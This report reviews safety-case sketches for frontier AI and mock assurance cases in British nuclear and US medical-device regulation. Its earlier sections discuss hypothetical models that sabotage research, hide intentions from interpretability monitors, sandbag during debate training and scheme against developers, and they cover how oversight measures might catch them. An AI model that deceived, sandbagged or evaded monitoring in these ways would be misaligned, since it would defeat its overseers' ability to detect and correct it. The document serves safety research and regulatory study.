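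The red team can measure the 90 days but not how patient attackers are, which Clymer and colleagues would estimate by surveying experts. Expert judgment is also the only evidence they list for several other claims, including that the test requests resemble real ones and that the formula errs on the side of caution. A regulator who distrusted the developer's experts would therefore have to reject a large part of the safety case.

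Safeguards that work at release may fail later, so the red team keeps looking for jailbreaks and the developer commits to correcting any dangerous deployment within a month. Clymer and colleagues chose the one-month limit arbitrarily, then simulated what would happen if somebody published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With their example figures, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices still had a lot of work to do.

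The safety case depends most on this delay. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is hard to justify when an attacker needs only a few requests or could do the harm within days. They also describe the formula as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A better assistant might cut a novice's work from months to days, making a one-month response too slow even with equally strong safeguards.

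### Arguing that a model is not deceiving its developers

Clymer and colleagues also had to assume that the assistant would behave in use as it had in tests. Part of their evidence was that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests, so a developer of a more capable model needs a better argument.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they could be, with stricter requirements at higher levels. *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (Grosse, 2024), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, considers a hypothetical model at the fourth level. Such a model might enable catastrophic cyberattacks or biological attacks, copy itself and survive in the outside world, or do AI research on its own. It might also sabotage the tests and monitoring that its developer relies on. Roger Grosse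 presented the sketches as examples for discussion, not as company policy.

One sketch relies on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. The claim is that the model is not planning sabotage, because researchers would see the plan in its internal activity. A technique called dictionary learning breaks this activity down into "features", patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts. If features of high concern, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan, appeared more than a handful of times while the model was in use, the company would withdraw it and go back to a weaker one. To check the method, one team would build a deliberately misaligned model and another would try to catch it. Researchers would also alter features to find out whether the model behaves differently when it believes it is not being tested.

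All of this assumes that researchers can find the right features, and Goldowsky-Dill, a researcher at Apollo Research, asked how they would. Features of high concern almost never appear in ordinary use, and dictionary learning generally finds only features that occur in its examples. Researchers could use examples of harmful behaviour from elsewhere, but they would have to hope that the same feature appeared when their own model was really plotting something. Someone replying on behalf of the sketch agreed that this was an open problem and might not be solvable, and suggested looking instead for combinations of features, such as an intention to do harm without any sign that the thought belongs to a fictional character.

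The interpretability sketch also assumes that the model cannot hide its thoughts from the monitor. Grosse thought it implausible that a model could do this, but noted that a real safety case would have to justify that judgment. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the sketches, a commenter proposed a way to test for this ability. Researchers had already isolated a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, so they could ask Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating that feature as little as possible, and check whether larger models were better at it. The exchange shows how publishing a sketch can lead to a practical test of an unsupported assumption.

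Another of Grosse's sketches is a case, based on incentives, that training did not teach the model to deceive people. During training, the model reasons in a private scratchpad that is hidden from the system that scores its answers. Researchers sort the answers by whether the scratchpad contains deceptive reasoning, compare the two groups' average scores, and track whether deception becomes more common. If deceptive answers do not score higher, training does not reward deception.

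Equal scores would not be enough, though, because a model that was already deceptive when this training began could stay that way. Grosse acknowledges that the argument needs separate evidence about the model's starting point. The argument also holds only if the scratchpad contains the reasoning that matters and behaviour in training carries over to real use. The remaining sketch assumes the model may be malign and relies on restrictions and monitoring to limit the damage.

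Grosse concluded that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". Researchers might fail to find reliable warning signs inside the model. The misaligned models they build for practice might not resemble a model that became misaligned by accident. A model might also do some of its reasoning outside the scratchpad.

### A safety case built on debate

Most work on deception has looked for evidence in test results. For example, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketches how evaluations could support the claim that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by covertly pursuing its own goals. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a theory of training as its central evidence.

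They invent an AI system, slightly better than humans, that does research inside an AI company. One copy gives advice to the staff and cannot run code. The other works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours on what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the company resets the datacentre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The top claim is that the system will not cause unacceptable outcomes, and it depends on four others:

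- Training has taught the agent to play a debating game well.
- An agent that plays the game well gives correct answers most of the time.
- The agent will not become much less accurate in use, because the company keeps training it.
- The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

In the debate game, two AI systems argue over an answer and a simulated human judge decides between them. The idea is that a person who could not check the whole answer might be able to judge a small dispute about one part of it. Examining every argument and counterargument would take far too long, so good debaters follow only one line of argument, which they choose by anticipating how the others would go. Buhl and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a single game between strong players is evidence about which moves were best, although most possible games are never played.

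A dishonest debater could win with an argument so complicated that neither side can find the flaw. Buhl and colleagues therefore use a version of debate in which one system breaks its argument into smaller claims and the other assigns a probability to each. They believe this makes such arguments a losing strategy. Their safety case also requires that the final answer not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, but they leave the evidence for this blank.

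How accurate the agent must be depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and 1 per cent are wrong. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about mistakes, so all 100 could be part of a single plan. The safety case then fails if sabotage would take 40 bad actions, but holds if it would take 500, provided that the reset prevents the agent from continuing the plan in its next run.

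The argument depends most on the assumption that the debaters try to win during training. A debater might never use a strong counterargument because it is hiding it from people, and training cannot reward a move that the debater never makes. This resembles sandbagging, except that it happens in training instead of in a test. Buhl and colleagues want "exploration guarantees", evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, but admit that nobody knows how to obtain them. They still prefer this problem to detecting scheming, which is harder to define than giving up reward.

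They do not think anyone could turn the sketch into a strong argument with current techniques. Besides the missing guarantees, they expect the quality of human judgment to be one of the hardest parts. Random errors by judges should even out over many debates, but if most people share an error, the agent would learn to give the wrong answer.

AI companies are already using agents while these problems remain unsolved. Anthropic's 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes heavy use of the model inside the company for coding, generating data and other agentic work. The hypothetical agent in the safety case sketch worked in an isolated datacentre that the company kept resetting. An agent with broad access to a company's working systems can do damage in more ways, so it is much harder to defend the claim that the company can tolerate its mistakes.

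Real safety arguments have also looked less tidy than the sketches. Anthropic (2025) judged Claude Opus 4 to be below the ASL-4 threshold for AI research, but used a report on the model to practise the sort of argument it expected to need above that threshold. According to *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk report*, the report used no interpretability and its evidence was fuzzy, whereas sketches tend to be full of formal logic. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, found that work on real deployments revealed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

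### What safety engineers found missing

The sketches borrow a method from older industries, and specialists in that method think the sketches leave out too much of it. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) reviewed the AI literature from the standpoint of safety engineering. Their main objection is that most sketches begin when the model is finished. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout the design, not because test flights ended without a crash. An AI safety case should likewise cover decisions made during development, such as which dangerous material to remove from the training data, and should stay in use until the developer retires the model.

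They also object to the structure of some arguments. In the cyber template, for example, the evidence about novel attacks sits directly under the claim, with no stated argument connecting them. They want developers to use ordinary risk management tools, such as a log of known hazards and a named person who decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

Feakins and colleagues built an illustrative safety case from existing AI research. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider the hazard of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while hiding different ones, and the hazard that the model could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each hazard, the case sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

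In the CBRN example, the training data contain dangerous information, and the dataset is too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse harmful requests. This training is imperfect, so the developer adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Someone then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the safety case records that decision.

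This is a better account of how a developer should manage risk, but it does not solve the problems that the earlier sketches failed to solve. A list of controls shows where evidence is needed, but does not show that the controls work. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, and suggest that a developer might accept the remainder. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the model could do in the remaining cases, and on whether it has stopped scheming or has only learned to recognise the tests.

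Their treatment of extreme risks also has a gap. They note that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the harm would seem infinitely severe, and they suggest that the principle of reducing risk "as low as reasonably practicable" eases this difficulty. But that principle lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm. A regulator would still need to set a maximum acceptable probability.

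The sketches were never presented as complete safety cases, which partly answers the main objection. The AI Security Institute said that a full case for a current model would also have to address the company's safety culture and staff training. Goemans and colleagues designed their template for release decisions, and expected developers of more capable systems to need safety cases for earlier decisions, such as whether to continue training. The debate sketch answers the objection better, because most of its evidence concerns how the developer trains the model.

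These answers work better for the individual papers than for the literature as a whole. If most partial cases start with a finished model, combining them will not explain how the developer built it. Feakins and colleagues also disagree with another paper by AISI researchers, which they read as implying that arguments about a company's culture are relevant only to less capable systems. They think culture may matter more as systems become more capable and remain hard to understand.

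### Who responded to the sketches

The AI Security Institute reported that feedback on the cyber template had revealed many disagreements, and hoped it had begun to resolve them. The paper acknowledges input from 23 people. Neither document records who disagreed with whom or what changed as a result, so a developer or regulator who was not involved cannot learn much from the process.

The public responses are more informative, but they come mostly from researchers. Goldowsky-Dill questioned whether the evidence in the interpretability sketch could be obtained. Readers on the Alignment Forum also argued about how realistic a test has to be when the model might be trying to evade its monitors. The objections from safety engineering came more than a year later and were about what a safety case should cover.

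No regulator responded on the record in any of these exchanges. AISI's researchers helped write the cyber, misuse and debate sketches, but AISI does not decide whether a company may release a model. The sketches therefore provide no direct evidence of what an official with that power would accept.

Two commenters on the Alignment Forum disagreed about whether official demand would help. The first said they would halve their estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe if AI companies routinely published and updated real safety cases as detailed as Grosse's sketches. The second replied that the easiest way to establish that norm was for AISI to demand safety cases, and that companies would then produce them "kinda begrudgingly" without taking them seriously. The first commenter lowered the expected reduction from a half to perhaps a quarter, but still hoped that if a company published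 a weak case a year early, it would face enough criticism to make it improve the case.

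## Mock assurance cases in Britain's nuclear sandboxes for AI

In two regulatory sandboxes, in 2023 and 2025–26, Britain's nuclear regulators, who can refuse a company permission to go ahead, discussed mock cases for AI with the companies they regulate. The cases covered software that looks for defects in metal, guides a robot arm or sorts waste, all much simpler systems than those in the sketches. Participants often called the documents mock assurance cases because they covered security and the environment as well as safety. These sandboxes are the most direct evidence so far on whether mock cases help regulators and companies learn about AI.

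### How the regulators set up the 2023 pilot

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the Environment Agency regulate Britain's nuclear sites. Companies were asking how they would judge AI, and the agencies had little established good practice to refer to. Their report, *Pilot of a regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence in the nuclear sector*, describes how a panel of experts met in March 2022 and decided that it would learn more from specific uses of AI than from AI in general. Members prepared examples for their next meeting, scored them and chose two. One system would help inspectors find defects in the structure of a plant. The other would control a robot inside a glovebox, a sealed container for handling radioactive material.

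The government's Regulators' Pioneer Fund, which gives grants to regulators to encourage innovation, paid for the project. The Control and Instrumentation Nuclear Industry Forum (CINIF) contributed money to hire Adelard, a consultancy with experience of both safety cases and AI that had worked with ONR before. Adelard wrote the mock cases from the industry's point of view and ran the discussions. The project had to fit into eight months, and the regulators thought an industry-funded contractor would help them finish on time. Using a contractor also meant they did not have to write the arguments they would then criticise. But Adelard had no product to sell, so the workshops could not show how a company reacts when a regulator criticises the case for its own system.

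At first the regulators planned three workshops that would go through the safety case in increasing detail. They took the idea from generic design assessment, ONR's early review of new reactor designs. Discussions with the expert panel showed that if the group worked out the claims, arguments and evidence in sequence, a serious problem might emerge only near the end, with little time left to deal with it.

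The regulators therefore borrowed a method from software development. A broad "sprint" workshop would review the whole case and pick out the hardest questions, which "deep dive" workshops would examine. The regulators spoke with the Civil Aviation Authority, which had run sandboxes for three years and advised them to prepare for failure. Many applications in its sandboxes fail, but participants quickly find out what the problems are.

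In the sprint workshop, the participants first questioned the description of each system, and then Adelard presented an outline of the mock case. The participants wrote their thoughts on a shared electronic board under headings such as "key evidence" and "challenges". For the glovebox, these ranged from the greatest force the robot's arms could exert to how to dispose of the AI system at the end of its life. The group chose four topics for each application, and Adelard wrote a more detailed case for the deep dives. There the participants asked what claims and evidence each topic needed, and whether it was a "show-stopper" under current regulation.

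The regulators found that groups of about 15 worked best and that people who joined remotely contributed less readily. They also held separate early sessions for industry and for regulators, which helped people voice their first concerns. Apparently, some participants were reluctant to speak freely in front of the other side even though the exercise had no formal stakes.

### The claims in the mock case

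Adelard's top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. This is too vague to check directly, so the argument substitutes a more definite claim, that the system meets a set of requirements. The substitution works only if meeting the requirements really does make the system acceptable, which the mock case states as a claim of its own. The rest of the argument depends on three others:

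- *The requirements are sufficiently defined.* The case divides this claim into safety, security and environmental requirements. One requirement for the glovebox might be that the arm never presses on the wall harder than the wall can bear.
- *The system meets the requirements initially.* The evidence would include tests in the place where the robot will work, since tests at the factory may not reproduce the lighting and temperature on site.
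- *The system meets the requirements in the future.* Motors age, conditions change and somebody may retrain the software, so the dutyholder has to show how it would notice a change in the robot's behaviour.

For AI, the first claim can be the hardest to support, because companies tend to use AI for tasks whose rules nobody can write down in full. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a research report for ONR, points out that if somebody could specify the right response to every input, a conventional program could probably do the job. In practice, the training data become the specification, and they may not match what the designers wanted.

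The third claim is about a period that many AI sketches barely cover. In the Heron fragment, the only claim about the future is a forecast of whether Heron will gain a dangerous ability. The forecast does not cover what happens if the company retrains Heron or customers start to use it differently.

### Both problem statements needed rewriting

The participants could not begin with the claims because neither application was clear enough to argue about. The panel described the inspection system as AI that would use plant information to support claims about the plant's structure. It also included digital twins (computer models that mirror a working plant) and probabilistic estimates of how long components would last. This was too broad, so the organisers moved both topics to a separate workshop.

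The new statement began from existing practice, in which human inspectors detect defects with a probability of about 90 per cent. The AI could act as an adviser that recommends places to inspect, or as a supervisor that can decide on its own to leave a place uninspected. The second role is more dangerous, because nobody would look for a defect that the system had missed.

The glovebox statement was only one line about optimising a robot's movements, and the participants thought it was too vague and too simple to teach them much. Their new version described highly radioactive material that technicians process by hand, with leaks and injury to the operator as the main hazards. It also set out two ways of using the AI. In one, a person moves the arms and the AI pushes back to prevent collisions. In the other, the robot does the whole task while a person watches from elsewhere.

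A developer and a regulator can easily disagree because they have different systems in mind, and the pilot shows that a workshop can reveal this early. The evidence is modest, because the panel had written short descriptions for an exercise, whereas a company preparing a real application would presumably know what its robot was for.

The group then discussed different topics for the two applications. For structural inspection, these were how to introduce the AI in stages, how people and AI interpret data from several sources, how to keep the safety case valid when the system is retrained, and what skills staff would need. For the glovebox, they were numerical claims about reliability, the design of the surrounding system, the handover between robot and human, and later modifications.

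ONR and the Environment Agency concluded from these differences that AI in nuclear plants needs flexible principles more than detailed rules. Two applications are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. In the 2025–26 project, participants also discussed weld inspection and waste sorting under the same four topics, so the choice of topics may depend as much on how the organisers run the exercise as on the technology.

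### No number for an AI component

The pilot's most definite result concerned reliability. Nuclear safety cases often state how likely a piece of equipment is to fail. The glovebox group did not think anyone could currently give such a figure for an AI component, and feared that trying to do so would encourage the wrong behaviour. Earlier attempts to give AI a safety integrity level, a standard grade of reliability for safety equipment, had also failed.

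The group still thought that a robot's record of many hours in industrial service might support a modest numerical claim about its reliability. It also recommended judging the whole system by its outputs, because other equipment can limit the damage when the AI goes wrong.

Where a failure would have serious consequences, the regulators recommended assuming that the AI component fails. Its probability of failure should be set to 1 in the calculation until somebody finds a way to assess the uncertainty. As an invented example, suppose the robot arm would strike the glovebox wall once a year if the AI never intervened, and the dutyholder must keep breaches below one in 10,000 years.

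| Assumption about the AI | Strikes per year | How often the wall may give way |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents 99 strikes in 100 | 0.01 | Once in 100 strikes |
| It always fails | 1 | Once in 10,000 strikes |

Under the second assumption, the wall has to provide all the protection. The participants reached a similar view about a fully autonomous robot. They thought the key engineering change would be to replace the glovebox with a containment that could withstand any force from a faulty arm.

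Under the same rule, a reviewer would ignore the forty failed attacks, assume that Heron can attack a power grid, and ask what would stop it. The developer and the regulator would no longer need to agree about sandbagging. But Heron's developer could not build a stronger wall, as a robot's developer can, and would have to rely on safeguards such as filters and monitoring. Many of these are AI components themselves, so a strict reviewer would assume that they fail too.

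During the pilot, the group also thought that a system that keeps learning in service might conflict with two nuclear site licence conditions, which control how operators modify a plant and what operating instructions they follow. It recommended fixing the algorithm before use and controlling any later change. This would be useful for a company to know before it builds a continuously learning robot.

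The report attributes few views to ONR alone, but one came from the separate workshop on plant data. ONR considered it difficult to use machine learning as the primary argument in a safety case for components with the highest safety significance, although it might help engineers understand their safety margins. For components with lower reliability requirements, ONR thought that AI and plant data might support the case more directly. A company could use this distinction to decide where to try AI first.

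A year later, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators raised the same doubt in a joint paper (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024), writing that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component" (quoted by MeriTalk). This is not independent confirmation, because ONR helped write the paper and the regulators used the pilot's results in it.

### Real proposals in 2025–26

The second project lasted seven months and ended in March 2026. ONR received £260,000 for it, according to the Nuclear Industry Association's *ONR awarded £260,000 to develop AI capability in nuclear regulation*. When ONR announced the findings, it said more than 20 people from ten organisations had taken part. They included staff from Rolls-Royce Submarines, Sellafield, Nuclear Restoration Services and the company building Hinkley Point C.

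These four dutyholders brought applications that they were already considering. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes them in some detail:

- *Weld radiographs.* One AI component would sort X-ray-style images of welds into those with defects and those without, and another would decide which defects needed action. A human radiographer would check only a sample of the AI's decisions. The developers wanted a 90 per cent probability of detecting defects that need action, at 95 per cent confidence, which is the current industry standard.
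- *Radioactive sludge.* The AI would watch video of falling drops of sludge, estimate from their changing shape how runny the sludge was, and advise an operator how far to fill a storage container. The first target was to characterise at least two drops correctly out of every three.
- *Sorting waste.* The AI would pick out certain items by sight, a job that people do now, and a conventional gamma detector would check their radioactivity. The AI's detection performance was about 80 per cent. The existing manual process had sent no items to the wrong place.

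This much detail lets a reviewer ask much more precise questions, such as how many test images the weld system needs to meet its target. A system that detected exactly 90 per cent of defects would find all of 29 randomly chosen defects less than 5 per cent of the time, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Finding all 29 defects would therefore meet the target, as would finding 45 out of 46. If the regulator wanted the same assurance separately for three kinds of weld defect (pores, wormholes and lack of fusion), the developers would need at least 87 images.

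Even a few dozen images may be hard to get, because good manufacturing produces few defects. ONR suggested that developers consider early whether data from other applications, or synthetic data, would be suitable. The developers also trained and tested their models without any images of normal welds, so the tests could not measure how often the system would flag a normal weld as defective.

ONR describes the waste sorter's gamma detector as checking the items that the AI has identified. If it checks only those, it cannot catch items that the AI overlooks, and an AI with 80 per cent detection would overlook many. The mock case would need a claim about what happens to the overlooked items.

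The project reused the three main claims of the 2023 mock case. Participants met online for a two-hour technical workshop and a half-day sprint on each use case, and then in person for a one-day deep dive. They also studied a University of York method for assuring machine learning in autonomous systems.

ONR said the main difference from the pilot was the level of detail in the companies' applications, and that the real examples were key to getting concrete results. Bowman found much the same with safety arguments about deployed AI models. But the second nuclear project could also draw on the first, and it considered only simple systems that learn from labelled examples, perform one task and stop learning before they enter service. Either of these differences could have made the discussion more concrete.

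The restriction also limits what AI developers can learn from the results. Heron is a general-purpose generative model, and ONR observed that such models are harder for a person to check than whether a system that meets the restriction has found a defect in a radiograph.

According to ONR, examining roles with more bearing on safety helped clarify "what is, and is not, likely to attract regulatory attention". Companies are supposed to learn this from a mock case, but ONR did not list which roles were likely to attract attention and which were not. Its technical findings are mostly advice, such as agreeing early with suppliers about evidence, because suppliers may treat their data as intellectual property.

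### "No fundamental reasons" and the research reports

The main result of the second project was that ONR identified "no fundamental reasons" why the proposed approaches would be incompatible with the existing regulatory framework. ONR cautioned that it had limited information and that whether the systems could meet safety and environmental requirements would depend on their detailed design.

The bar for this result was also low, because British nuclear law mostly sets goals and few technologies are incompatible with it in principle. In some of the applications, the AI had only a minor role, and other steps in the process would partly make up for its mistakes.

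ONR's announcement of the findings was less careful. It presented the project as showing that companies could safely use AI in more ways under existing rules. The discussions showed that participants could imagine an acceptable safety case, which is a useful but much weaker finding, and nobody in the project showed that any of the systems was safe. A company that read only the announcement could wrongly conclude that ONR had largely accepted its kind of system.

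Two research reports that Adelard wrote for ONR, which ONR dates to April 2026, are more pessimistic. In the one on the characteristics of AI, Adelard concluded that an AI component cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software. It called the difficulty of specifying the right behaviour and the limits of testing "effectively insurmountable" with current technology for all but the simplest applications.

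An engineer who tests a conventional program at the edges of its operating range can often infer that it will work in the middle. This inference does not hold for an AI model, which may fail on an input that closely resembles one it handled correctly. Developers often split one dataset into a training set and a test set, so if the dataset lacks, say, images of a rare defect, the test will not reveal the gap. Adelard also advised against relying on the confidence score that some models attach to their answers, because there is little evidence of how it relates to the chance of being right.

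Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) divides the work into three phases and places the British nuclear industry early in the first. It recommends starting with systems that pose minimal safety risk, and warns that AI may not be feasible in some safety-critical applications. Summarising the research, ONR says that nobody has yet found suitable ways to assure safety and security where an AI failure would have significant consequences.

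The sandbox finding and the research can both be right, because the sandbox exercise was about whether the rules leave room for a good argument, while Adelard considered whether anyone has the evidence to make one. Adelard also accepted that using AI could be justified if its benefits outweigh its risks and the rest of the system can tolerate its failures. ONR reported early signs that good system design might make an adequate case possible in some applications. The remaining dispute is over how much other equipment has to surround the AI, which will differ between a sludge monitor and a reactor's protection system.

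Adelard's research is not an independent check on the 2023 pilot, because Adelard wrote the pilot's mock cases, ran its workshops, and had already studied AI for ONR in an earlier project. The workshops and the research agree that nobody can put a reliability figure on an AI component, and this agreement partly reflects the judgment of one consultancy. The claim may well be correct, but the number of documents that repeat it is a poor measure of its support.

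### Who disagreed, and who judged the results

A mock case is meant to expose disagreement between companies and regulators, but the official reports record little of it. Most of their conclusions describe what "the group" considered. They don't say, for example, whether a dutyholder argued for a reliability figure and a regulator refused, or whether everyone had given up on such a figure before the workshop began. The failed attempts to grade AI suggest that at least some participants already had doubts.

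Readers cannot tell what anybody learned without a record of each participant's views before and after the discussion. Some of the consensus could also hide disagreement. For example, an inspector and a robot manufacturer might agree to assume that the AI fails, but the inspector might mean this as a permanent principle and the manufacturer as a temporary measure until better tests exist.

The people who ran the projects also judged their success. For the pilot, ONR and the Environment Agency cited very positive feedback from stakeholders, and ended each session with a discussion of what had gone well. Tom Eagleton, ONR's head of innovation, called the pilot "successful" in ONR's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023). In the second project, the partners reported the discussions had reduced their uncertainty, and regulators said they understood AI better.

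This feedback deserves some weight, since experienced inspectors and engineers probably know whether a meeting was worth their time. But the second project aimed to accelerate the use of AI, and its funder wanted regulators to encourage that, so people who thought AI had no place in a nuclear plant would have had less reason to come. None of the measures shows whether participants got better at predicting what evidence a regulator would accept.

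Neither project had a comparison group. The regulators said the mock case added "a great deal of value" because it gave people a clear framework to prepare from and to challenge. The same 15 people might have learned as much from a two-page description of the robot and a good chairperson. To find out, the organisers could have given the mock case to one group and only the description to another, and asked both to list the evidence they would require.

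The findings do not bind anyone, either. ONR said that an independent team would make any future decision about AI in the nuclear sector. This protects ONR's impartiality, but companies cannot be sure that the inspectors who assess their real applications will agree with those they met in the sandbox. ONR could reduce that uncertainty by giving the same mock case to assessors who had not taken part and publishing any differences in judgment.

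The evidence will improve if the proposals move forward. ONR planned to review the second project with its partners in early 2027, about a year after the project ended. If one of the companies has submitted a real safety case by then, the reviewers could compare the regulator's objections to it with those raised in the sandbox.

ONR says that sandboxes need dedicated funding, and it is considering whether industry could pay for future ones. It is also considering a cheaper format in which fewer people stress-test an idea early to find any fundamental shortfalls. CINIF has already paid for mock cases once. If companies chose to pay again, that would be stronger evidence that mock cases are valuable than a favourable comment at the end of a workshop.

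### RegLab and the missing national differences

The British pilot led to an international version called RegLab, short for "regulatory laboratory". Sefta and Smeatham (2025) trace its history in *International Regulatory Sandbox*. Regulators from Canada, Britain and the United States held a trial in November 2024 with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research body, and other partners. They considered AI that plans plant maintenance autonomously and AI that writes safety documents. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) then started a larger project, which runs until 2027.

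OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* describes the first full round, for which about 30 people from seven countries met in Toronto in October 2025. Their hypothetical AI system monitored readings from many sensors in a nuclear plant for anything unusual. It could give early warning of a fault. More controversially, operators could use it to justify running the plant closer to its permitted limits.

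The participants developed a mock case for the system and examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). When they considered running closer to the limits, they insisted on several independent layers of protection. One option was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model of the plant. They also concluded that an AI system's ability to explain its answers would not be enough to justify using it where the safety consequences are serious. These conclusions are close to the British view that the equipment around the AI has to provide much of the protection.

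RegLab could have tested ONR's belief that Britain's goal-setting regulation can accommodate AI better than systems based on detailed rules. Regulators from several countries looked at the same mock case, so the organisers could have asked each one what evidence it would require and whether its rules would allow the system. Instead, both Nuclear News and OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* present the group's collective conclusions and mention no disagreement between national regulators. The participants may have agreed, or the reporting may have left out their differences. The participants did note that giving regulators live data from a plant could shift legal responsibility or change what regulators expect, and national laws might well differ on this.

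OECD NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026) reports that about 40 people from eight countries met in Jeju, South Korea, in May 2026 for the second round. They discussed AI agents that plan maintenance, first under human supervision and then with full autonomy. A regulator's answer to the autonomous version would be more relevant to frontier AI than anything in the British projects, because that version's safety case can no longer rely on a person to approve each decision.

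## Mock submissions and fictional products in medical regulation

Reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were working through practice applications by 2005, long before Britain's nuclear regulators tried a mock case for AI. The FDA decides whether companies may sell drugs and medical devices in the United States. It also answers thousands of questions a year about real devices before companies apply to sell them, so a mock submission is worthwhile only if it teaches people something these exchanges don't. The best reason to think it can is that outsiders may read a mock submission and the reviewers' objections to it, whereas the exchanges about real devices are confidential.

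### Questions before an application

A pre-submission is a formal written request for the FDA's feedback on a device that a company plans to test or sell. The company can ask for a written answer, with or without a meeting afterward. According to the FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025), the company should ask specific questions about topics such as laboratory testing, cybersecurity or the safety of a material inside the body. The process is voluntary, and the agency finds that its feedback helps most when companies request it before they run their tests.

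The FDA does not intend a pre-submission to be an early review of a company's data. Under the same rule, Heron's developer could ask whether six weeks of training by an outside team would be an adequate check for sandbagging, but could not submit the results of the forty trial attacks and ask whether they showed that Heron was safe. A company therefore learns from a pre-submission how the agency thinks it should collect evidence, but much less about how the agency will weigh the results. A mock submission can include results, because the writer can invent them or take them from an old study.

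The FDA particularly recommends pre-submissions for a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes changes it intends to make to a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Participants in Britain's first nuclear sandbox worried about software that keeps learning. A maker of such software can use a pre-submission to propose limits on future changes and get the FDA's feedback on them before it applies.

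### How far the answers bind the FDA

The FDA may still refuse an application from a company that followed all its advice, because its reviewers may raise new questions when they see all the evidence together. A company may ignore the advice, but its application should then explain why. Nuclear regulators' early feedback does not bind them either, but the FDA has at least specified when it expects to stand by its advice.

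Device companies pay fees towards the cost of FDA reviews, and in return the agency negotiates deadlines and procedures with them. Under the current agreement, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, the FDA intends that its feedback "will not change" if the application is consistent with what the company described earlier. The FDA can revise its feedback if there is an important new issue of safety or effectiveness, which might come from the company's data or from changes in science or medical practice. Managers must agree to any such revision.

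The agreement also covers meeting minutes, which the company drafts and the FDA corrects. If the two sides cannot agree on how to describe a significant issue, the final minutes record the disagreement. The official reports on the British nuclear sandboxes would have been more informative with minutes of this kind.

In the year to September 2025, the FDA counted 4,198 pre-submissions towards its targets, compared with 3,465 applications under the 510(k) procedure. That procedure is the most common route to market, and requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The target for a pre-submission is written feedback within 70 days, or five days before a meeting if that is sooner. As of 30 September 2025, the FDA had met this target for 97 per cent of that year's requests that had fallen due, and for 99 per cent of the previous year's 4,087, according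 to its *Performance Report to Congress Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY 2025*.

These figures measure speed, not whether the feedback was sound or whether companies that received it had an easier review. The FDA believes early contact may shorten reviews, and it can check this because it asks companies to cite their earlier pre-submissions when they apply. It warns that if they don't, any future analysis of the programme's effectiveness may leave their device out.

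Negotiators of the next agreement have taken up concerns about consistency. The draft, the FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, would let a company that received contradictory answers ask a supervisor to review them within 60 days. The FDA would also introduce a shorter procedure for follow-up questions and aim to answer them within 45 days. Certain first requests would cost $2,000, which the FDA would deduct from the fee for a later application, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities review consistency*.

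Companies with new technology may still find the final review hard to predict. In *MDUFA VI vs. MDUFA V* (2026), the consultancy Innolitics tells its clients to expect the FDA to object to their first study whatever its quality, and to keep about half of their evidence budget for a second. It also calls quick feedback "optics, not signal" when it comes from officials who will not review the application. Innolitics has a commercial interest in these warnings, but the one about feedback applies to any mock case.

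The FDA keeps the existence of a pre-submission confidential, subject to disclosure law, so its answer to one company does little to help the next company with the same problem. A single company also has little reason to pay for an argument about a new method that the whole industry might use. Trade associations and non-profit groups can ask the agency general questions, but several groups have gone further and invented a specific product to ask about.

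### A heart lead and its virtual patients

An implantable defibrillator detects dangerous heart rhythms and stops them with an electric shock. A wire called a lead connects it to the heart, and years of bending can break the wire. Few leads fracture during a trial, so researchers need many patients to measure the fracture rate precisely. Manufacturers already use engineering models to predict how a device will perform. *Virtual Patient Model (VPM)*, from the Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), describes a plan to make trials smaller by counting some of those predictions as evidence. MDIC is a non-profit whose members include manufacturers, software companies and the FDA.

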